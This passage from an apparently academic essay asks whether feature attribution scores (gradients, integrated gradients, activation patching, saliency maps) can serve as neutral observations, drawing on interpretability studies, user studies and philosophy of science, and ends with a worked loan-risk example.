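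Variation between prompts can itself be informative. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used one patching method to score every edge of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. The edge rankings fell into about five groups. Problems where the first number was longer used the edges differently from problems where the second was longer, and the model's accuracy on a problem and its mirror image sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. Forcing one circuit on all the problems would have hidden this sign that the model had not learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

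A result deserves more confidence when it survives many reasonable choices. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several output measures, since agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies this idea by rerunning discovery under many settings, counting how often each edge appears, and sorting the edges into core, contingent and noise. So far it has been tested only on models of one to two billion parameters with short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change when the dataset changes by a limited amount.

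The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on which choices the researcher varied. For $\max(A, B)$ with both inputs at 1, replacing $A$ alone has no effect whether the new value is 0, 0.5 or anything else up to 1. A study that tried ten such values would get the same result each time and could report, with apparently strong support, that $A$ does nothing. The researcher would discover the mistake only by removing both inputs together or patching in the other direction.

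## Can attribution scores serve as neutral observations?

All ten patches in the $\max(A, B)$ example would be accurate measurements, but the researcher would still draw a false conclusion from them, so accuracy alone does not make an observation neutral. Gradients, integrated gradients (IG) and patching effects each only partly meet the three requirements for neutrality.

### Applying the three requirements

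A neutral score should not depend on which accepted method produced it. Gradients, IG and patching effects all meet this standard once researchers agree on the exact quantity they want. One output and one input have a single gradient, which any correct program will return. IG has a single value once the baseline is fixed, and so does a patching effect once the component, prompts and output measure are fixed. But few people want to know the average gradient along a straight line from a black image. They want to know what mattered, and the gradient and IG are competing methods for answering that question that can give different answers. The same is true of patching with zeros and patching with another prompt's activations.

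A researcher should also be able to obtain the score without assuming the point in dispute. IG gives a feature a score of zero, whatever the network, when the feature has the same value in the input and the baseline. Patching likewise gives zero to any component whose activation is identical in both runs. An analyst could identify these cases before running the backward pass and label them "not measured" instead of reporting a zero. The gradient has no forced zeros, but using it assumes that importance means the response to a small change.

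The last requirement is that the score should change when the network changes in a relevant way. Replacing the weights with random ones changes the gradient and IG's signed scores, and it almost always changes a patching effect, since patching runs the network. But each kind of score misses some changes. At $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, IG gives the same score to $x$ and $4x - 3x^2$, although raising the feature raises the first output and lowers the second. The gradient at $x = 1$ is the same for $x$ and $\min(x, 1.1)$, although the second stops rising at 1.1. When $A$ and $B$ are both 1, removing $A$ has no effect on a network that computes $\max(A, B)$, just as it has no effect on a network that ignores $A$.

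### Where the theory comes in

Theory can enter attribution through what a method computes, the settings someone chooses, and how people interpret the result. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) makes a similar distinction for scientists who use machine learning. It argues that people can train a predictive model with little theory of the subject, but still need that theory to apply the model and interpret its predictions. The paper is about theories in fields such as physics and biology, not assumptions about the network itself, but attribution follows the same pattern.

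The computation relies on the least disputed theory. A gradient needs only calculus. IG also assumes completeness, meaning that the scores should sum to the change in output, and this rules out some accurate descriptions. In example B, where the loan is the smaller of two amounts, occlusion gives scores of $(1, 1)$ because the loan falls to zero without either feature. That description is accurate, but a complete method can't report it because the scores sum to 2 and the output changes by only 1.

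The method's settings add more theoretical assumptions, because a baseline or a second prompt defines what the analyst means by a feature or component being absent. Interpreting the scores adds still more, especially when they are shown as an image.

### What people see in a saliency map

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents that learn to play video games by trial and reward. Of 90 papers, 11 drew conclusions about an agent from such maps, making 46 claims in total. Every claim treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty went on to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could hardly be tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show otherwise.

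Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims, stating which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. They tested three claims of this form by changing the state of the game instead of blurring pixels, so the game could still produce the altered screens.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can open a tunnel through the wall that lets the ball reach the top rows. The maps were bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent aimed at it. If it did, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the brightness weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. This is good evidence against inferring a general skill from one map. It does not prove that the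 agent never aimed at tunnels, because the researchers measured the brightness and not where the agent sent the ball. Duhem would have pointed out that the experiment tested the claim about the agent together with an assumption about how maps respond to what an agent has learned.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game, where the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The researchers reset the displayed score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less under all four changes, usually because it died early, but the brightness over the score changed over time almost as it had before. The drop in earnings confirmed that the displayed score mattered to the agent, as the map indicated. But the claim was about how the agent used the score, which the map didn't show.

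The third claim came from watching the maps, in which enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, and it was close to zero when the researchers deliberately moved the enemies. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting pictures can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers find the pattern they expected.

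Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, describe how such expectations may operate. They propose that people assume a classifier will decide as they would, and then compare its saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves for each possible label. If $e$ is the map, $d_c$ the region people draw for label $c$, and $P(c)$ their guess without a map, the belief after seeing the map is

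$$P(c \mid e) \propto P(c)\,\exp\big[-\lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, d_c)\big)\big]$$

where sim measures the similarity of two maps and $\lambda$ is a single number that the researchers fitted to the data.

In a preregistered study, participants saw 89 images and guessed which of two labels a network had chosen. The network was right on only 30 of them, but the 41 people who saw no attribution map guessed that it had chosen the correct label 73% of the time. The 46 people who saw maps were about 14 percentage points more accurate at predicting the network's mistakes but slightly less accurate at predicting its correct answers. On 33 images, the maps made people's predictions less accurate.

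The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers across the images. Part of that correlation comes from the guesses people made without a map, which the theory takes as given, but a version that ignored the maps did significantly worse. The researchers had registered all their analyses in advance except this correlation.

The theory implies that readers would learn nothing about the prediction from the map that exposed how a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow. Most people would outline the animal for either label, so a map covering the snow resembles neither drawing. The two exponential factors are then about equal and cancel out, leaving people's belief unchanged. Readers could still learn from the map if they stopped comparing it with their own drawing and asked why the snow was bright.

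Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared people with and without maps, 55.3% reported a benefit, 29.8% a harm and 70.2% no effect. The percentages total more than 100 because one study can report different results in different conditions, and they don't measure how large or reliable the effects are. The kind of task mattered more than the attribution method. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs or biases in a model, and did little for people who had to classify ordinary images themselves.

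The review also lists typical misreadings. People tended to infer that a prediction was correct when the map highlighted an informative part of the image, and maps could lead them to accept wrong predictions. Medical experts sometimes diagnosed problems in normal images. Even AI experts sometimes stopped looking for other problems after finding an apparent one in a few examples. These errors would occur even if every score were correct, so a better formula cannot remove them.

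### Does agreement between methods count as evidence?

Computing several attribution scores and trusting what they agree on helps more when the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two methods names the wrong top feature in 30% of cases, choosing among ten wrong features with equal probability. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature in 49% of cases and on the same wrong one in about 0.9%, so a feature they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If the second method is a near copy of the first, a feature they agree on is right only about 70% of the time.

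Attribution methods often share the same baseline assumption, which can make their scores agree. For the patient whose blood sugar is zero, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar a score of zero under IG, occlusion, DeepLIFT and baseline Shapley values. An analyst could then report that four methods agree that a fatal reading played no part in the risk estimate.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that shared conditions can force agreement. They consider every method that is complete and linear and that gives no credit to a feature the model never uses. For a smooth model, any such method gives feature $i$ the score

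$$\phi_i(x, f) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0) + \phi_i(x, R)$$

where $x_0$ is any chosen point and $R$ is the part of the model that a straight-line approximation at $x_0$ leaves out. If the model is linear, $R$ is zero and all these methods return the same scores. If it is nearly linear, the scores can differ only a little, provided that the methods themselves respond smoothly to small changes in the model. Agreement within this family may therefore show that the model is close to linear, which is worth knowing. It cannot support the choice of baseline, because $x'$ is the same in every method's formula. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to the whole family.

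Jain and Wallace argued from tests on a BiLSTM that a network's attention weights do not explain its predictions, partly because the weights correlated weakly with simple attribution scores. Other researchers then presented a stronger correlation with such scores as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful. That evidence is sound only if the established attribution methods are a reliable standard, so Neely and colleagues checked in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* how well those methods agree with one another.

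They trained each of their two text models three times on each of five datasets and explained 500 test examples per trained model. Wherever a method needed a baseline, they used the padding token, a filler symbol with no meaning. The table gives the range of Kendall's tau over the five datasets:

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IG and Grad-SHAP, which is built on IG | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
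| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which is built on DeepLIFT | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| LIME and IG | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |

On DistilBERT, the only methods that agreed even moderately were those built on one another. A researcher checking an IG result would have found support from Grad-SHAP but mostly not from LIME. For the BiLSTM on film reviews, LIME agreed fairly well with IG, at 0.50 and 0.65. This agreement is more informative because LIME fits a model to outputs without using gradients, but it does not show that a padding token is the right replacement for a missing word.

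A low tau can also exaggerate the conflict between methods. For one film-review sentence, the average tau between all the methods was 0.01, although nearly all of them marked the word "technically" as important. They ordered the remaining words differently, and tau gives those words as much weight as the important one. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, since many rankings may be equally faithful to the model. They suggest testing several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. The studies of how people read maps are evidence against using intuition this way, since people relying on it would reject the map that highlighted the snow.

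### Are the scores too laden to settle anything?

Some would conclude that attribution scores depend too heavily on theory to settle disputes between rival accounts of a network. The closest developed argument concerns sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of items from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these tools depend on assumptions even though they seem to be driven only by data. Using one means assuming that the network represents concepts linearly and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Two popular designs add the assumption that a concept is rarely both weakly active and important. No method can separate concepts from activations alone without some assumption about their structure.

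Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose, because a safety guarantee requires more precision than a crude intervention. Two researchers with different goals can therefore accept the same data and statistics and still disagree about what they mean.

A sparse autoencoder assumes that concepts are sparse, so it cannot settle whether they are. Similarly, IG cannot settle whether one number per feature is an adequate description, because it returns one number per feature for any model. This limit applies only to disputes about the assumption itself, such as whether credit is additive, and not to disputes about whether a classifier uses snow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not draw the sceptical conclusion either. They hold that a network contains an actual internal computation for an explanation to match, and they require explanations to be falsifiable.

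Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers brain activity from changes in blood flow. Sceptics say that the method is circular because researchers assume that the mind consists of separate processes located in different places, then interpret their scans as showing those processes. Aktunç (2021) replies in *Productive Theory-Ladenness in fMRI* that scans also depend on theories about magnetic resonance and blood flow, which are independent of any theory of the mind, and that these theories make the data reliable by letting researchers identify errors and control for them. This independence is Kosso's condition for a trustworthy observation.

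Some useful theory about attribution doesn't depend on any view of what the network is doing. For example, completeness can be used to check whether an approximation of integrated gradients (IG) has used too few gradient calculations, and a reliability score derived from calculus flags doubtful estimates in attribution patching.

According to Aktunç, earlier work in physics and physiology had already established the connection between blood flow and neural activity. Attribution lacks comparable evidence that a high score means the network relies on the feature, except in networks where someone planted the answer, such as the one that read the correct digit from a bright corner. Even with sound physics, the standard analysis found apparent brain activity in the dead salmon. The scanner worked but the statistics were at fault, which was clear because a dead fish could not respond to anything.

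### Are they objective relative to a question?

A more favourable view is that a score, like a velocity, is objective once someone states what it is relative to. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are facts.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau give this view a mathematical basis. Suppose a method is linear, and its scores barely change when the model's outputs barely change. A classical theorem then implies that each score is an integral of the model's outputs:

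$$\phi_i(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{i,x}(y)$$

The weights $\mu_{i,x}$ can be positive or negative, and they depend on the method, the feature and the input but not on the model. They are therefore a precise statement of the question, which the analyst fixes before running anything. For the score of $x_1$ in example B, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, two methods weight the same four outputs differently:

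| Input | Output | Weight in occlusion | Weight in baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | +½ |
| (0, 3) | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| (1, 3) | 1 | +1 | +½ |
| Score of $x_1$ | | 1 | 0.5 |

The comparison with velocity fails in one respect. Shapley values can't be converted into occlusion scores the way one velocity can be converted into the other by anyone who knows the train's speed. At this input, $0.5x_1 + x_2/6$ and $\min(x_1, x_2)$ both have Shapley values $(0.5, 0.5)$, but their occlusion scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$ respectively. A researcher who publishes only the scores leaves out what others need to answer their own question. Publishing the four outputs would let anyone compute either score, so the outputs are a better candidate for the neutral observation.

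Even when the question behind a score is stated, it may be one that nobody would ask. IG and the gradient fall outside the theorem because they depend on slopes, which can be large even when the outputs hardly vary. The function $0.01\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ stays within 0.01 of zero, yet IG from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives the features scores of 10 and −10. These scores are correct relative to the baseline and the path, but they would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what the model does with its inputs.

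In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) treat attribution scores as observations. They start from constructive empiricism, the philosopher van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must agree with everything observable but need not be true of what can't be observed. They propose keeping a permanent record of a model's inputs and outputs, along with an interpretable substitute that reproduces every recorded output. Whoever maintains the record must repair the substitute when a new case contradicts it. Because many substitutes could match the same outputs, they add attribution scores to the record to narrow the choice. They do not claim that this reveals the model's "real reasoning".

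In their example, a small network sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. LIME picks up to three important measurements for each animal, and the substitute's rules use only those measurements. If two animals match exactly on the measurements LIME picked but the network labels them differently, no such rule can cover both. The algorithm then allows one more measurement and rebuilds the rules. If it still fails using every measurement with a positive score, the researchers take this as a sign that LIME may not be working as intended.

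A score can fail this test, but the test is lenient because exact matches on several continuous measurements should be uncommon. The result also depends on the choice of LIME, since another method would select other measurements and could lead to different rules that fit every recorded output equally well. The framework addresses this openly by requiring its maintainers to document how they obtained each observation. In the example, this documentation includes LIME's settings and a rule that discards any case where all the scores are negative.

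### Are they a source of hypotheses?

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring rather than explaining. Leavitt and Morcos likewise argue that an interpretability method need not test hypotheses if it suggests ones that other methods can test. This fits the evidence that maps help people most in finding bugs and biases, where a suspicion is useful even if it turns out to be wrong. Researchers use attribution patching in a similar way, to choose which components to patch.

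The follow-up test needs assumptions too. Replacing the snow with grass assumes that the new picture is ordinary enough for the classifier to treat it normally. But that assumption differs from the one behind the map, and a researcher can check it separately, for instance by replacing the snow behind animals that the classifier recognises from their faces. For the map and the test to both support a false claim, two unrelated assumptions would have to fail.

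Features that an attribution map misses are harder to deal with than false leads, because researchers test and discard false leads but don't test features with low scores. If the baseline is white, the snow gets no score and the right hypothesis may never occur to anyone. The experts who stopped looking after finding one problem show how this can happen even with a good map. Scores used for exploration therefore need a check for missed features, such as running the follow-up test on a random sample of low-scoring ones. Guided-AP similarly patches randomly chosen components as well as the top ones.

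The exploratory view fits activation patching less well, because a patching effect is already an experimental result. It becomes a hypothesis only when someone generalises from it.

### A worked dispute

Suppose a lender's model estimates risk in points and refuses anyone above 50. Rosa and Imran both study the case of an applicant who has debts of 60,000 dollars and a credit history of two years. Rosa thinks the debts drove the refusal, and Imran thinks it was the short history. Neither has seen the formula, which is

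$$\text{risk} = 5D + 4\max(0,\ 10 - H)$$

where $D$ is debt in tens of thousands of dollars and $H$ is the length of the history in years. The applicant's risk is $30 + 32 = 62$.

Rosa uses IG with a baseline of zeros and Imran uses it with the average approved applicant, who has 50,000 dollars of debt and nine years of history. They then run the model on some altered forms:

| Result | Debt | Credit history |
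|---|---|---|
| Score from zeros | +30 | −8 |
| Score from the average approved applicant | +5 | +28 |
| Risk if this field alone matched the average approved applicant | 57 | 34 |
| Risk after a year's realistic change in this field alone | 47 | 58 |

The last row assumes that the applicant could repay 30,000 dollars in a year, while the history can only grow by one year.

Rosa's score for credit history should not persuade Imran. Both accept that a longer history never raises the risk in this model, so with a baseline of zero years, history can never receive a positive score for any applicant. Rosa's choice of baseline therefore ruled out Imran's answer before the model ran. Switching to occlusion or Shapley values would not help, because the two features act separately in the model, which makes all three methods give the same scores for a given baseline.

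Imran's scores are better evidence, because they could have favoured Rosa. If the applicant had owed 120,000 dollars, debt would have scored 35 and history 28. Rosa can still object that Imran chose to compare the applicant with approved applicants, and the objection is fair if she wants to know what the applicant could do next. The last two rows show that each of them is right about one question. The applicant's history explains why the lender refused this person and approved others, but of the two changes, only repaying debt would lead to approval within a year. If they disagreed about nothing else, the dispute ends once each of them says which question they are answering.

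Now suppose Rosa also claims that the model predicts a higher risk for people with a short history only when they have heavy debts. This claim is about the model itself, so its truth doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. She and Imran agree in advance to run the model with two years of history and with nine, at debts of 0, 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 dollars. Rosa expects the gap in risk to grow with debt, and Imran expects it to stay the same. The gap is 28 points at every debt level, so Rosa has to give up the claim, just as Imran would have had to accept it if the gap had grown from 0 to 40.
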